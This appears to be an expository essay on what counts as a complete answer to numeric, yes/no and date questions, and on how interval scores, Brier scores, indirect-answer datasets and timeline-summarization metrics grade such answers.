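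Sometimes an answer that holds for one number implies nothing about higher or lower numbers. If five people can play a game, nothing follows about whether four or six can. So a complete answer to "With how many people can you play this game?" must include every permitted number, for instance "between four and six". Beck and Rullmann also imagine a university that lets students take either four courses or six to eight, so a single range would be wrong.

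Suppose an analyst asks how large a pay rise would be enough to stop staff from leaving, and 4% would be enough. The answer "10%" is true, since a 10% rise would also be enough, but a company that acted on it would waste a lot of money. A judge that checked only whether the answer was true would accept it.

"John read five books" does not strictly exclude a sixth. Beck and Rullmann therefore borrow a stronger notion of an answer from the semanticist Irene Heim, which adds the information that the answer is complete. In most cases it gives the same result as the partition theory. They do not apply it to every question, however. If 86 people came to an event, someone who knows that there were no more than 90 can answer "How many people were there at most?" with "90", although "86" would be more informative. Beck and Rullmann treat this as a mention-some question, which any reasonable upper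 bound answers. They do not define "reasonable", but a bound of one million would clearly be too high.

A few questions have no most informative answer. In *Too Many Alternatives*, Fox restates an argument he developed with Martin Hackl about the odd question "How much does John not weigh?" Suppose John weighs 150 pounds, and read "weighs d pounds" as "weighs at least d pounds". Then he does not weigh 151 pounds, or 150.5, or 150.1. Each statement is more informative than the one before, and the series never ends because the scale is dense, meaning there is always another weight between 150 and the last one named.

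Adding a rule can make the question acceptable. "How much radiation are we not allowed to expose our workers to?" sounds fine, and it can have a complete answer. If the law allows every dose below 20 units and no others, 20 is the smallest forbidden dose. "How much food is the company not required to give its workers?" still sounds odd. If the company may give less than some amount, it may also give less than a slightly smaller amount, so there is no smallest amount it is not required to give.

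Counting is harder to explain this way. "How many kids do you not have?" sounds just as odd, yet a parent of three could answer "four", the next whole number. Fox and Hackl conclude that language treats every scale as dense, even the one for counting children. *An interval-based semantics for degree questions* proposes a less drastic explanation, that answers name intervals instead of single values. If Jack is six feet tall, his height is not in any interval below six feet or in any interval above it. Neither fact implies the other, and no single interval covers both without including six feet. This explanation also works for whole numbers, which seems a good reason to prefer it. On either account, these questions have no complete answer, because no true answer implies all the others.

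Intervals are useful for ordinary questions too. In *Short answers as tests*, Zhang treats the complete answer to "How tall is John?" as the most informative interval that contains his height. That interval is a single point, 5 feet 11 inches, if the measurement is very precise, and wider if it is rougher. This leaves open how wide an answer can be and still count as complete.

### Round numbers and "about a third"

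Speakers often state a single number but mean an interval. Cummins (2019), in *Some contexts requiring precise number meanings*, notes that people can judge "100 people attended" true when 98 or 102 did. The usual explanation is that 100 is a point on a coarse scale and stands for every number closer to it than to any other point on the scale.

Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, argues that listeners can interpret round numbers as approximate without a general bias toward approximation, as long as speakers prefer short expressions or salient points on a scale. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to give an exact count or to round to the nearest ten, and that all counts are equally likely beforehand. An exact speaker says "forty" only for 40, while a rounding speaker says it for all ten counts from 35 to 44. A listener who hears "forty"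 should therefore put the odds at ten to one that the speaker rounded, while a listener who hears "forty-seven" can conclude that the speaker gave an exact count.

How loosely a number can be stated depends on the question. *Loose Talk, Scale Presuppositions and QUD* (2019) explains loose uses of numbers as a way to make a statement relevant to the question under discussion. Suppose turnover fell by 34 percent and the manager says "about a third". That answer is complete for an analyst who wants to know whether the company did as well as a rival that cut turnover in half, because it rules out a half. It is partial for an analyst who wants to know whether the company met its target of a 33 percent cut, because "about a third" includes figures on both sides of the target.

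The approximation also has to be close to the actual figure. A fall from 30% to 22% is a 27% relative drop, so "about a quarter" is a fair description. "About a third" would imply a fall of ten points instead of eight.

### The trade-off between accuracy and informativeness

People who don't know an exact figure can answer with a range. A wider range is more likely to contain the truth but gives the listener less information. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster studied how people choose the width of the range and which answers listeners prefer.

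In Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, the opening example is about two men who both arrive at a meeting at 5:15. One had promised to come at "5:00 pm" and the other at "fivish". The first seems later, because he claimed more precision. Yaniv and Foster capture this by dividing the error by the width of the estimate:

normalized error = (t − m) / g

An interval contains the true value t when (t − m)/g is between −0.5 and 0.5, where m is the best guess or the midpoint of the interval and g is the interval's width.

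*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) models how listeners evaluate an estimate by adding a penalty for its width to a penalty for its normalized error, which is the distance from the interval's midpoint to the correct number, divided by the interval's width. Yaniv and Foster tested the model in three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. In one case, participants compared two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", knowing that the correct number was 159. Ninety percent preferred the first, although only the second contained the correct number. The normalized error is 1.4 for the first and about 0.06 for the second, so under this model, the penalty for an interval 25 times as wide must have outweighed that difference for the participants who preferred the first.

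Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, then studied the people who produce estimates. Three groups of 43 or 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. One group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, choosing among scales that ranged from very coarse to exact. Another had to give intervals they were 95% sure contained the answer. The third gave a best guess with a margin of error.

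| | Choice of scales | 95% intervals | Guess with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the truth | 55% | 43% | 45% |
| Typical size of error, divided by width | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| Widening needed to contain the truth 95% of the time | 9 times | 17 times | 15 times |

The group that should have been right 95% of the time was right 43% of the time, and its intervals were not significantly wider than those of the other groups. Widening them enough to reach 95% would have made them useless. Yaniv and Foster give the example of someone who estimates the US population at 200 to 260 million. An interval 17 times as wide with the same midpoint would run from below zero to 740 million.

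But the wider a person's interval was, the larger their error tended to be. Yaniv and Foster calculated this correlation across questions for each person, and it averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 in the three groups. When people chose among scales, they were right between 37% and 56% of the time on every scale except the coarsest, which always contained the truth. They evidently chose coarser scales when they knew less. So "the 1920s" is best read as a sign that the speaker expects to be wrong by about a decade, not as a guarantee that the event happened in that decade.

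Psychologists have usually blamed narrow intervals on overconfidence. The philosopher Mandelkern and a co-author consider this too hasty, because people also want their guesses to be informative. The 1997 results fit both explanations, since overconfidence and a dislike of vague answers would each lead people to give narrow intervals. The 1995 result about the United Nations is harder to explain by overconfidence, because the participants already knew the answer. But that result shows what listeners value, and speakers may have other reasons for being precise.

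Yaniv and Foster add that a listener can tell at once how informative an estimate is, but learns whether it was accurate only when the true value is known. The same probably applies to the people whose preferences train reward models. They can see that "8.3 points" is more precise than "five to ten points" without checking either.

Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people strategically adjust the precision of their answers to balance accuracy against informativeness. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) point out that this works only for people who know enough. With less knowledge, any interval narrow enough to be informative is too narrow for the speaker to be confident in. Their participants often gave the informative answer anyway, even though they had full control over the interval's width. They could avoid this conflict by answering "don't know" when that was available,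 but a scoring scheme that gives no credit for "don't know" removes that option.

### Scoring an interval

Yaniv and Foster's model describes preferences, but a grader also needs a fixed exchange rate between width and error. The interval score, a standard measure in forecasting, provides one. Suppose a forecaster gives an interval from l to u that should contain the true value x with probability 1 − α. The score is the width plus a penalty for missing:

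S(l, u; x) = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − x) if x is below l, or + (2/α) × (x − u) if x is above u

There is no penalty if x lies inside the interval. Lower scores are better here. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), most recent work uses this convention, but an influential earlier paper gave better forecasts higher scores, so it is worth checking whether higher or lower is better for a published score.

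For 90% intervals, α is 0.1 and each unit of error adds a penalty of 2/0.1 = 20. If the true value is 12, three possible answers score as follows.

| Interval | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 11 to 11.5 | 0.5 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 10.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The narrow miss scores worse than the sensible interval but far better than the interval that covers almost everything. The documentation for *interval_score*, a function that calculates the measure, describes an option to report the width and the penalties separately. This is useful for grading because an answer with 100 points for vagueness needs a different correction from one with 100 points for error.

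With a penalty of 2/α, forecasters can't improve their expected score by pretending to be more or less certain than they are. If a forecaster raises the upper end of a 90% interval by a tiny amount, the width always grows by that amount, but the penalty falls by 20 times as much whenever the true value lies above the interval. Raising the end therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of a value above it is more than 1 in 20, or 5%. The same applies to the lower end, so the best interval leaves 5% on each side and contains the true value 90% of the time.

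The required coverage can change which answer wins. At 90%, "140 to 150" United Nations members scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190, which beats the 250 for "50 to 300" and matches what most participants preferred. At 95%, each unit of error adds 40 to the score, so the narrow interval scores 370 and loses. Anyone who grades a language model's estimates this way should state the coverage in the prompt. The score is also in the same units as the quantity, so averaging scores from questions about countries and questions about percentage points would mean little unless the grader first put them on a common scale.

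An answer can have a good interval score and still be incomplete. Even if "between five and ten points" accurately reflects what the manager knows, it leaves open several possible falls in turnover. It is complete only if the analyst asked for a range or needs nothing more precise.

### Replies without a number

Some replies specify a number without containing a numeral. "None" is a complete answer to "How many people left in March?" because it means zero. "It doubled" is a complete answer to "By what factor did the training budget grow?" It also gives the increase in dollars if the listener knows the original budget. Similarly, "By exactly as much as we promised" gives the increase to an analyst who remembers the promise.

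Without such knowledge, a reply of this kind can be empty. Zhang's example is answering "Who smiled?" with "The ones who smiled", which must be true but tells the listener nothing new. A numeric equivalent is "Turnover fell by the difference between last year's rate and this year's".

The reply "Nobody has measured it" is harder to classify. If the analyst asked what figure the company had recorded, the reply is complete, because the absence of a record is one of the possible answers. If the analyst asked how much turnover actually fell, the reply is not even a partial answer, because it rules out no amount. It may still be the best reply available, since the analyst learns from it that asking the manager again is pointless. A grader should record it separately from evasion, or a model will learn that inventing a figure scores higher than admitting there isn't one.

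A list of actions does not fix a value in any of these ways. An analyst could work out the fall in turnover from new recruiters and longer training only if they already had a reliable formula for converting one into the other. Without a formula, the manager could add the recruiters' names, salaries and start dates, but these details would not rule out any size of fall.

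## Complete answers to yes/no questions

A yes/no question divides the possible worlds into two cells. For "Did turnover fall?", one cell contains the worlds where it fell, and the other contains the worlds where it rose or stayed the same. "Yes" leaves only the first cell, so it is a complete answer even though it doesn't give the size or date of the fall.

Conditional replies such as "If Bob came, Ann did" rule out neither cell, so they are not even partial answers. Agha and Warstadt (2020) point out that this is a problem for theories that require a relevant reply to be at least a partial answer, because "If it rains" is clearly a relevant reply to "Should we cancel the picnic?" A grader therefore can't measure how responsive such a reply is by counting the cells it rules out.

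The words "yes" and "no" also don't always pick out a cell. Krifka, in *Questions, Answers and the Structuring of Information*, treats them as operations on the statement p in the question:

yes(p) = p

no(p) = not p

This works for "Did John praise Mary?" But after "Did John not praise Mary?", a listener can take p as either "he praised her" or "he didn't", and Krifka notes that both "yes" and "no" can then mean that he didn't. A manager asked "Did turnover not fall?" should therefore say "It fell" or "It didn't fall".

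Stressing a word can also change what a listener expects. If the question is "Did JOHN praise Mary?", a bare "no" feels incomplete to most people because they want to know who did. Similarly, a bare "no" to "Was it the wage increase?", from the real earnings call, would have left the analyst wondering what had reduced turnover.

### Indirect answers

If someone asks "Is he coming?" and hears "He is ill", they usually conclude that he isn't. The reply doesn't strictly imply this, because people sometimes turn up ill, so the listener also relies on general knowledge. Suppose he was as likely to come as to stay away, and that 20% of people who stay away are ill, compared with 1% of those who come. After the reply, the odds that he is staying away are 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. The listener can also assume that the speaker mentioned the illness because it bears on the question.

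Indirect answers are common. *I'd rather just go to bed* (Louis, Roth and Radlinski, 2020) cites older studies in which 13% of answers to yes/no questions in ordinary conversation were indirect. In the paper's own sample of 6,327 exchanges from films, only 53% of the replies contained a direct word such as "yes", "no" or "maybe". People may answer indirectly to explain a refusal, deal with the next question in advance, sound more polite, or prevent a misunderstanding that a curt "yes" would cause.

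Louis and colleagues built a dataset called Circa to study how well computers could interpret indirect answers to yes/no questions. Crowd workers wrote yes/no questions for ten everyday situations, such as talking to a friend about food. Other workers answered them without using "yes", "no" or similar words. A third group judged how the person asking would understand each reply, with five people labeling each pair. Circa contains 34,268 question-answer pairs, drawn from 3,431 different questions.

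At least three of the five labelers chose "yes" for 42% of the pairs and "no" for 32%. Another 7.5% were a conditional yes, and about 7% were "probably yes" or "probably no". For 8% of the pairs, no label had a majority. All five labelers agreed on the exact label for only 49% of the pairs, or 71% when "probably yes" was merged with "yes" and "probably no" with "no". So people often disagreed about whether even a cooperative, casual reply was a firm answer.

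The researchers then trained BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters that is tiny by current standards, to predict the merged labels.

| What the model could see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it always chose "yes") | 49.3% |
| The question only | 56.0% |
| The reply only | 81.7% |
| The question and the reply | 87.8% |

Most replies, such as "I would love to", evidently carry strong clues even without the question. But a model given only the reply makes characteristic mistakes. When the question was "Is there something you absolutely won't eat?" and the reply was "I really dislike bananas", it predicted "no", although the speaker meant yes.

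Louis and colleagues also tried turning each question into a statement, such as "I like Italian food", and having a model test whether the reply implied or contradicted it. "I love Tuscan food" implies it, so the answer is yes. Without further training, the model got only 28.9% of the labels right, far fewer than always choosing "yes" would. One likely reason is that many indirect answers, like "He is ill", don't strictly imply or contradict the statement.

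The weakest results were for uncertain replies. A model trained on the more detailed labels classed 69% of the "probably no" examples as a plain "no". One person, asked whether they had ever bought a romance novel, said "I prefer to read horror books." That suggests a no, but someone who prefers horror may still have bought a romance novel.

Recent models are far more capable than BERT, but they also don't always draw the implied conclusion. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studied reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and found that this reasoning makes them read "some" and "or" literally. If the question is "Did everyone finish the training?" and the reply is "Some did", most people hear a no. Read literally, "some" is compatible with "all", so the reply leaves open whether everyone finished. When the researchers offered three possible answers instead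 of two, the commercial models they tested chose the implied reading at most 9% of the time.

The paper also shows how to check whether a model is biased toward answering "yes". The researchers removed the speaker's sentence to see whether the model still answered "yes", and reworded the question so that "no" fitted the implied reading. Anyone who uses a language model to grade yes/no answers could run the same two checks.

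The manager's reply about recruiters is much weaker evidence than "He is ill". Suppose 60% of managers whose turnover had fallen would answer "Did turnover fall?" with a list of measures, and 30% of those whose turnover had not fallen would do the same. Starting from even odds, the list raises the probability of a fall to only 67%. An analyst who believes that managers with good news nearly always announce it would put the probability lower still. Two analysts can therefore infer different answers from the same list. The manager hasn't committed to either answer, and if turnover turns out to have risen, can truthfully say that nobody at the company claimed otherwise. A judge that counts the list as a "yes" is therefore giving credit for something it inferred itself.

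### Helpful additions

Suppose a customer asks a barista, "Do you have iced tea?", and the café has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. "No" completely answers the question, but most people would add "but we have iced coffee". In van Rooy's decision-based account, however, a complete answer is one that settles the asker's decision, and the addition may settle what the customer orders.

The best addition to a yes or no depends on why someone is asking. In 1979 the psychologist Herbert Clark reported how liquor merchants answered the question "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" They were more likely to give the exact price if the caller had first said "I want to buy some bourbon", and more likely to give just a yes or no if the caller had said "I've got $5 to spend". Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues reproduced this effect in *Why do you ask?* with a mathematical model of an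 answerer who infers the asker's goal.

Usually the asker doesn't state a goal, so the answerer has to work it out from the question itself. A later model, from Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, describes this in four steps:

1. A literal answerer would give only a true "yes" or "no".
2. The asker expects such an answer and tends to choose the question whose answer would help most with their decision problem D. This gives Q(q | D), the probability that someone with that problem would ask question q.
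3. The real answerer reasons backward from the question to the problem: P(D | q) ∝ Q(q | D) × P(D). Someone who asks for iced tea probably wants iced tea.
4. The answerer tends to choose the reply r with the highest score, which rewards information and usefulness and subtracts the effort of saying it:

score(r) = (1 − β) × information(r) + β × V(r) − w × C(r)

Here V(r) is how useful the reply is for the asker's likely goals, C(r) is its cost, and β and w are weights. Linglib, a library of linguistic theories in computer-checkable form, contains a simplified version of the iced-tea case in which both weights are 0.96. It assumes the customer is five times as likely to want iced tea as any one of the other drinks. The usefulness of each drink comes from human ratings, and each drink the barista mentions adds 1 to C(r). The information term is the logarithm of the probability that a listener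 would assign to the café's actual stock after hearing the reply. These values produce the following scores.

| Reply | Usefulness | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 3.40 | 0 | 3.18 |
| "No, but we have iced coffee" | 5.56 | 1 | 4.32 |
| "No, but we have soda" | 4.24 | 1 | 3.05 |
| "No, but we have Chardonnay" | 3.31 | 1 | 2.17 |
| "No, but we have" all three | 7.13 | 3 | 3.97 |

The full list is the most useful reply because it helps the customer whatever they want. Without the penalty for length, it would easily rank first.

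In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023), Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues gave 162 people short scenes like the one in the café and let them type their own replies. About 52% of the replies mentioned only the best substitute, 20% added nothing to the "no", 18% mentioned a similar but less suitable item, and 10% listed everything. The full version of the model predicts 62%, 22%, 14% and less than 1%. It gets the order right but underestimates how often people list everything.

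An answerer could produce the same pattern by naming whatever most resembles the requested item. A second experiment, with 130 people, therefore kept the items the same and changed the asker's purpose. In one scene from Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins's *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, someone asks "Do you have a blanket?", and the available items are a pillow, a sleeping bag, bubble wrap and a carpet. A sleeping bag is the best substitute if the asker is having friends to stay, while bubble wrap is better for packing a mirror. People's suggestions changed with the purpose, which resemblance alone can't explain.

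The researchers gave the same scenes to GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that OpenAI kept updating until 2022. The table shows some types of reply in the second experiment.

| Who answered | Only the best substitute | Everything | Just "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-3, no example | 6% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-3, with an explanation of the reasoning | 28% | 39% | 0% |
| GPT-3, with an example answer | 54% | 0% | 0% |
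| GPT-3, with both | 45% | 9% | 0% |

Without an example or explanation, GPT-3 gave the whole list fourteen times as often as people did. Giving it one good example fixed this and worked better than explaining the principle. But GPT-3 then named the item most similar to the requested one, such as the pillow, in 18% of its replies, compared with 10% for people. The pillow is a poor addition because it is little use for either purpose.

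Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people may have been briefer because they had to type every word, with copying and pasting disabled. The model of the iced-tea case predicts the same, since the full list scores highest once the penalty for words is zero. Reading the list still takes effort, so a developer who wants shorter answers has to include a penalty for that effort in the reward.

These results are specific to old models and prompts. An earlier version of GPT-3 gave a plain "no" up to half the time. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) later used GPT-4o-mini to carry out separate steps of the four-step model. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how well one item could replace another had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings. It was less reliable at judging whether the longer replies were true in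 the scene. Overall, the versions that split the task into steps matched people's replies better than a single prompt that walked GPT-4o-mini through all the reasoning.

The same study asked 50 people why a reply like the barista's was reasonable. Of their explanations, 43% mentioned the asker's goals or wishes, and another 20% mentioned features that mattered for the goal, such as being cold and non-alcoholic. Only 21% mentioned general similarity. This is modest support for the model, because people's explanations of a reply may not describe how they would have produced it.

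If an analyst asks "Did turnover fall?", a useful answer might be "Yes, from 30% to 22% over the past year, counting everyone who left." The figures let the analyst compare the company with its rivals, and the last phrase shows that the fall isn't limited to resignations. An analyst forecasting next year's costs would benefit more from knowing the cause, so a good answer would be "Yes, after we hired recruiters and improved training." The "yes" confirms that turnover fell, so the hiring and training explain the fall rather than only suggesting that it happened. Some additions matter because "yes" alone would mislead. For example, if turnover fell only because the company closed its worst branch, a cooperative manager would say so.

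### False presuppositions

The question "Have you stopped losing staff?" presupposes that the company was losing staff. "Yes" implies that it no longer is, and "no" implies that it still is. If nobody has ever left, either word alone would be misleading. The complete answer is "Nobody has ever left" or "No, nobody has ever left", where the correction makes clear what the "no" denies.

When a yes/no question rests on a mistaken assumption, a complete answer corrects the assumption and answers any question the asker still has. For example, "Did turnover fall again this year?" assumes that turnover had fallen before. If it hadn't, the reply "It hadn't fallen before" corrects the mistake but leaves out whether turnover fell this year. If it did, a complete answer is "It fell this year, for the first time."

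The question "Have you stopped losing staff?" poses a different problem for the company whose turnover fell from 30% to 22%. The presupposition is true, and the strict answer is "no" because people are still leaving. But a bare "no" would suggest that nothing had improved. "No, but fewer people are leaving" avoids this. A grader that accepts only "yes" or "no" would penalize the corrections above and reward the misleading "no".

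### Questions about an uncertain future

When an analyst asks a manager "Will turnover fall again next year?", "yes" would be a complete answer, but the manager can't know whether it is true. "There is a 70% chance" rules out neither yes nor no. It does completely answer "How likely is turnover to fall?", and when nobody can know the outcome, that may be as much as anyone can honestly say. The same reply would be poor if the question were about last year and the manager could look up the figure.

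How much a probability helps depends on what the asker believed before. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* compares several mathematical measures of this help with people's judgments of how useful a reply to a yes/no question is. The result depends on the measure. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that turnover will fall and learns from the manager that the chance is only 50%. This reply scores −0.28 bits on a measure of uncertainty reduction, because the analyst is now less sure, but +0.32 bits on a measure of how far the analyst's beliefs moved. The second measure seems fairer to the manager, who has corrected an overconfident forecast.

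To grade a probability once the outcome is known, forecasters often use the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty is:

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

If the penalty is the squared error, its expected value is smallest when the stated chance equals the true chance. When the true chance is 70%, answering "70%" has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a flat "yes", treated as 100%, has an expected penalty of 0.30. Exact-answer checking would instead give "yes" a reward of 1 in 70% of cases and "70%" a reward of 0 every time, so a policy trained on it would learn to sound certain. No single outcome can show that "70%" was wrong, so a grader needs many forecasts to check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

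A conditional answer can be more useful than a single probability. Suppose the manager thinks turnover has a 90% chance of falling if the company raises wages and a 40% chance if it doesn't, and that a raise is 60% likely. The overall chance is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. An analyst who hears the two conditional figures, and not just "70%", can update the forecast once the company decides on wages without asking the manager again.

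## Complete answers to questions about dates and timelines

"When did turnover fall?" can ask for a date or a period, while "What happened after that?" asks for a series of events. Whether an answer is complete depends on which of these the asker wants.

| Request | Example | What a complete answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| One date | When did the company hire the recruiters? | The date, as precisely as the asker needs it |
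| A duration or an interval | How long did turnover keep falling? Over what period did it fall? | The length for a duration, or the start and end for an interval |
| A series of events | What has the company done about turnover since 2024? | Every event important enough to count, in order |

An interval such as "from January to June 2025" is more informative than a duration such as "six months" because it shows when the fall began as well as how long it lasted.

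### Single dates

*How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* gives the example "When did George Washington die?", to which "1799", "the 18th century" and "the second millennium" are all correct answers. Only the first is likely to be useful. If a question asks for a specific day, "in 2026" leaves 365 possibilities, "in March 2026" leaves 31, and "on 4 March 2026" leaves one.

Some people need to know a time to the minute, while others don't even need the exact day. In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber argue that someone whose watch reads 3:08 tends to say "3:10" because the rounded time is easier to process and often has the same consequences for the person asking. But "3:10" would be a bad answer for someone whose train leaves at 3:09.

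A grader that stores only one date can't give suitable credit for a coarser one. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, instead store a list of correct answers, from the most precise to the least. An answer is accurate if it matches any of them. If it matches the one in position i, its informativeness is:

exp(−λ × (i − 1))

The grader chooses λ, which sets how fast the score drops. With λ = 0.5, the right day scores 1, the right month 0.61 and the right year 0.37, while an answer that matches nothing scores 0. To maximize its expected informativeness, a model that is certain of the year would give a full date only if it is more than 37% sure of it. The separate accuracy score would always favor giving just the year.

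Language models often give the full date anyway. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2023 when Mark Bils was born, its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. The year was right, but at most one of the full dates could be correct. The researchers then had a model state what several sampled answers had in common, which in this case was "1958". Across their dataset, this raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average.

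In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns hospital discharge summaries into timelines. They count a date as wrong if it is either coarser or more precise than the summary supports. They tell the model that "a wrong date is worse than a coarse one", but their scoring doesn't reflect this. An event with the right label (for example, "approximate") gets half credit whether its date is false or too coarse. So if the summary contains the exact day, a model that isn't sure of it loses nothing by guessing instead of giving a coarser date.

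Dublin Core's *Extended Date/Time Format* describes a notation, originally from the Library of Congress, that can mark a date as uncertain or approximate, or leave some of its digits unspecified.

A date given relative to another event is a complete answer if the asker can date that event. "Two weeks after the training began" is enough for an analyst who knows the start date. Expressions such as "last night" depend on when the speaker used them. *Memory-T1* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone says on 10 January 2024 that some actors were together at an awards ceremony "last night", which means 9 January. A reader who finds the message without its date can't work out which night it was.

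Sometimes no date exists. If turnover has never been below 10%, "It never did" is a complete answer to "When did turnover fall below 10%?" Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, train models to recognize questions about time that have no correct answer.

### Deadlines that may move

Suppose the company is also building a scheduling app, and a customer asks, "When will it ship?" The manager replies, "We finished the design in May, hired testers in June and signed up ten trial customers in July."

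The reply names three months, but none is the shipping date. It suggests that the app hasn't shipped yet, which the customer already knew. Like the list of recruiters and training, it doesn't rule out any possible answer.

"On 4 March" completely answers the question of when a company plans to ship an app, but it is only a forecast of when the app will ship, because the plan may change. A manager who knows what could delay the app can say, "On 4 March if the security review ends by 21 January, and otherwise six weeks after it ends." If the review has no end date, "probably by March, and almost certainly by June" is more honest than a single day.

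A grader should compare such an answer with what the manager knew at the time. Even if the company later moved the deadline to May, "4 March" was still the right answer to a question about the plan in December.

### Overlapping intervals

An answer about an interval can be partly right. One way to score it is to divide the time that the answer and the true interval share by the time that at least one of them covers. This is the Jaccard index, which Du and colleagues use to compare the set of conversations a model cites with the set it should have cited.

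| Answer | Months shared | Months covered by either | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| "In 2025" | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| April to September 2025 | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| May and June 2025 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| July to December 2025 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

"April to September" gets only a third of the credit, although its duration of six months is right. A grader who checked only the duration would give it full marks. "May and June" gets the same score because it leaves out four months of the fall, though it adds no wrong ones. The index gives 0 to every answer that misses the interval completely, so July to December 2025 scores the same as July to December 2035.

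The purpose of the score matters here too. Du and colleagues train a model to find relevant conversations, and one part of its reward gives an event +1 if it lies fully within the period in question, +0.5 if it partly overlaps with that period and −1 if it lies outside. This is sensible for selecting evidence, but if the same rule were used to grade answers, it would give "May and June" full marks.

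### Which events belong in a timeline

Nobody can list everything that happened in a given period, because any event can be divided into smaller ones. Hiring a recruiter involves an advertisement, several interviews and a contract, and each interview contains dozens of questions. An exhaustive answer to "What happened?" therefore needs a standard of importance that determines which events count and how finely to divide them. An analyst can supply one by asking a manager for "every measure that cost more than $100,000". Without a standard, a grader can't judge whether the manager's list is complete.

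Even professional journalists choose different events and dates for timelines of the same story. In *Improving ROUGE for Timeline Summarization*, Martschat and Markert (2017) compare excerpts from the *Washington Post* and Associated Press timelines of the 2010 BP oil spill. The excerpts have no dates in common. Both include the failed "top kill" attempt to plug the well, but the *Post* lists it under 26 May and the Associated Press under 28 May. The *Post* also included President Obama's moratorium on new deepwater drilling, while the Associated Press included a remark by BP's chief executive that the spill was relatively small.

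A written standard makes the choice explicit, but not necessarily good. Two clinicians specified what to keep and leave out of the summaries in *CliniCIRCA*. To avoid routine detail, they excluded descriptions of a patient's mood recorded with examination findings, although changes in mood are central to psychiatric care. The researchers acknowledge this and warn against treating the summaries as the only correct account of a patient's history.

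Putting events in order requires dates that are precise enough. An event dated only "February 2012" may have come before or after one dated 5 February 2012. *LexKairos* (2026), a test of how well language models handle time in legal texts, therefore limits its ordering tasks to events with exact dates at least one day apart.

### Scoring a timeline

Timeline summarization is the task of writing a timeline from a collection of news articles. Researchers usually score the result against one or more timelines written by journalists, using two kinds of measure.

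Date F1 compares only the dates. Precision P is the share of the system's dates that are in the reference timeline, and recall R is the share of the reference dates that the system found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Content overlap compares the descriptions using ROUGE, which counts shared words or short phrases. The simplest version joins all the entries into one text, which discards the dates. A stricter version compares only entries with exactly the same date, so it would give the two newsrooms no credit for both covering the top kill attempt.

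Martschat and Markert proposed a compromise that pairs up entries and reduces the credit for each pair as the dates get further apart:

1. For every reference date d and system date e, calculate the weight t = 1 / (|d − e| + 1), where |d − e| is the difference in days.
2. Calculate the cost of pairing them, (1 − t) × (1 − s), where s is the word overlap between the two entries, from 0 to 1.
3. Choose the pairs with the lowest total cost, using each entry at most once.
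4. Multiply the number of shared words in each pair by t, add up the results, and divide by the total number of words in the reference timeline. This gives recall. Precision works the same way in the other direction.

The two entries about the top kill attempt are two days apart, so t is 1/3. If they share nine words, the pair counts as three. The content term in step 2 matters because matching by date alone would pair the *Post*'s entry for 27 May, about the moratorium, with the Associated Press's entry for 28 May.

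To test these measures, Martschat and Markert changed each of 17 journalists' timelines in a known way and compared the result with the original. An unchanged timeline scores 1. The table shows how much the F1 score for shared words fell.

| Change | Dates ignored | Exact dates only | Pairing by date and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one date and its entry | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Merge the two closest dates | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
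| Move every date by one day | 0 | 0.887 | 0.500 |
| Move every date by five days | 0 | 0.927 | 0.833 |

Ignoring the dates doesn't work. Pairing by date and content is the most sensible of the three, but it is still strict about dates. Moving everything by one day halves the score, while leaving out an event lowers it by less than three points out of 100. A historian might accept that trade-off, but an investor who missed a bankruptcy announcement would not. Martschat and Markert didn't test whether the scores matched people's judgments.

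Current systems are still tested with these measures and on some of the same test sets. According to *Who's important?* (2025), the T17 set covers nine news topics from 2005 to 2013, and the Crisis set covers four major crises. In the usual setup, the system also receives the number of dates to include, which reveals part of the standard for importance. A newer test, Open-TLS, requires the system to search the web for its own articles.

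*TimelineReasoner* (Zhang, Li and Dou, 2026) tested a system that repeatedly looks for gaps in its timeline and searches for the missing events. Its date F1 was 0.545 on T17, 0.351 on Crisis and at best 0.410 on Open-TLS. The reference timelines contain only what particular editors selected, so these low scores don't necessarily mean the system's timelines were poor. The two excerpts about the oil spill would have a date F1 of 0 if scored against each other.

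### Four events out of five

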